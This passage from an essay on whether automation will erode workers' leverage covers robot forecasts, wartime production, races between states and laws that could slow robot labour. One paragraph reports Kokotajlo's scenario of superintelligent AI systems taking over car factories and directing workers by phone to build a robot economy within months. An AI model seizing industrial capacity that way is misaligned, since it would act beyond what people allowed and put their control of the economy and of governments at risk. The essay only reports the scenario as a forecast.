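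Lee and Cotra differ about specialized machines. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would conclude that people had kept an essential role beside the specialized robots. If companies could use humanoids in more and more jobs, he thinks the share of work that robots do could reach 100 percent after a decade or so. Cotra would count any kind of automation that takes over tasks in chip factories and power plants. Her broader measure is better for judging the human check, because an employer can replace a striker with any machine that does the job, humanoid or not.

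In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* had risen to 74 percent. However, a low price is little evidence of reliability, and the owner of a cheap robot that needs a mechanic every week still depends on mechanics.

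The most direct evidence would come from strikes and other absences. When a port, a power station or a data center loses its staff for a week, its remaining output shows how much it needed them. During the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, about a third of the staff handled around four fifths of the traffic. If similar strikes did less and less damage, without more managers or soldiers filling in, the workers' leverage would be falling. Companies may keep such figures private, in which case workers could find out how much they are needed only by striking.

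### Races between states and laws that slow them

A government that fears a rival has reason to automate even if its own people would rather wait. Binder notes that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A country with few people but many automated factories could outproduce a much more populous one in drones and shells. If one American state banned robots, the factories could move to a neighboring state. If the United States banned them while China didn't, China would soon have the larger industrial base.

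Production can grow much faster when governments insist on it, as they do in wartime. Denain and Rivière found that American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Even so, building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. Forecasters seem to expect large public or private efforts to expand robot production. As of early December 2026, on Metaculus questions that Rivière posted under the name exmateriae, they gave an 80 percent chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031, and a 50 percent chance that an army will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone by then.

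Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, expects a much faster transition. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he described superintelligent AI systems taking over car factories and converting them to make robots, while directing unskilled workers by phone in the meantime. He thinks this could create a robot economy within months. His scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems Binder assumes, and even AI that managed workers very well would face the shortage of reducers.

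Authoritarian governments might automate physical labor fastest. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such governments have a structural advantage and could win an industrial race after losing the race to build AGI. They plausibly have an advantage because they can hold down consumption and put more of the country's output into new factories. In Binder's model, a country that reinvests all its output produces twice as much after two years as an initially equal country that reinvests half. Authoritarian governments could therefore be among the first to stop needing their people's labor, and they also have the most to gain from no longer needing their people's consent.

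Laws could still slow the process. Binder agrees, but considers a few years of delay unimportant compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right about economic growth over a century, but a few years could matter to people trying to keep a government accountable, because that time could include an election or allow a legislature to pass rules on who controls automated forces.

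An agreement between rivals could further slow the shift to robot labor if each could check that the other was complying. Kokotajlo favors such agreements and wants more research on how to verify what AI chips are doing. Robot factories might be easier to verify than chips, since 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas would be hard to hide. But a country could claim its factories were making ordinary cars, then convert them to build robots in less than a year.

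The form of a law also affects how much power it leaves with workers. A rule that a person must sit in every driverless truck keeps drivers employed, but in an emergency the company or the government could suspend the rule and send the trucks out with no one aboard the same day. If the law instead banned the company from buying driverless trucks, the company would have to wait for them to be built before it could replace its drivers.
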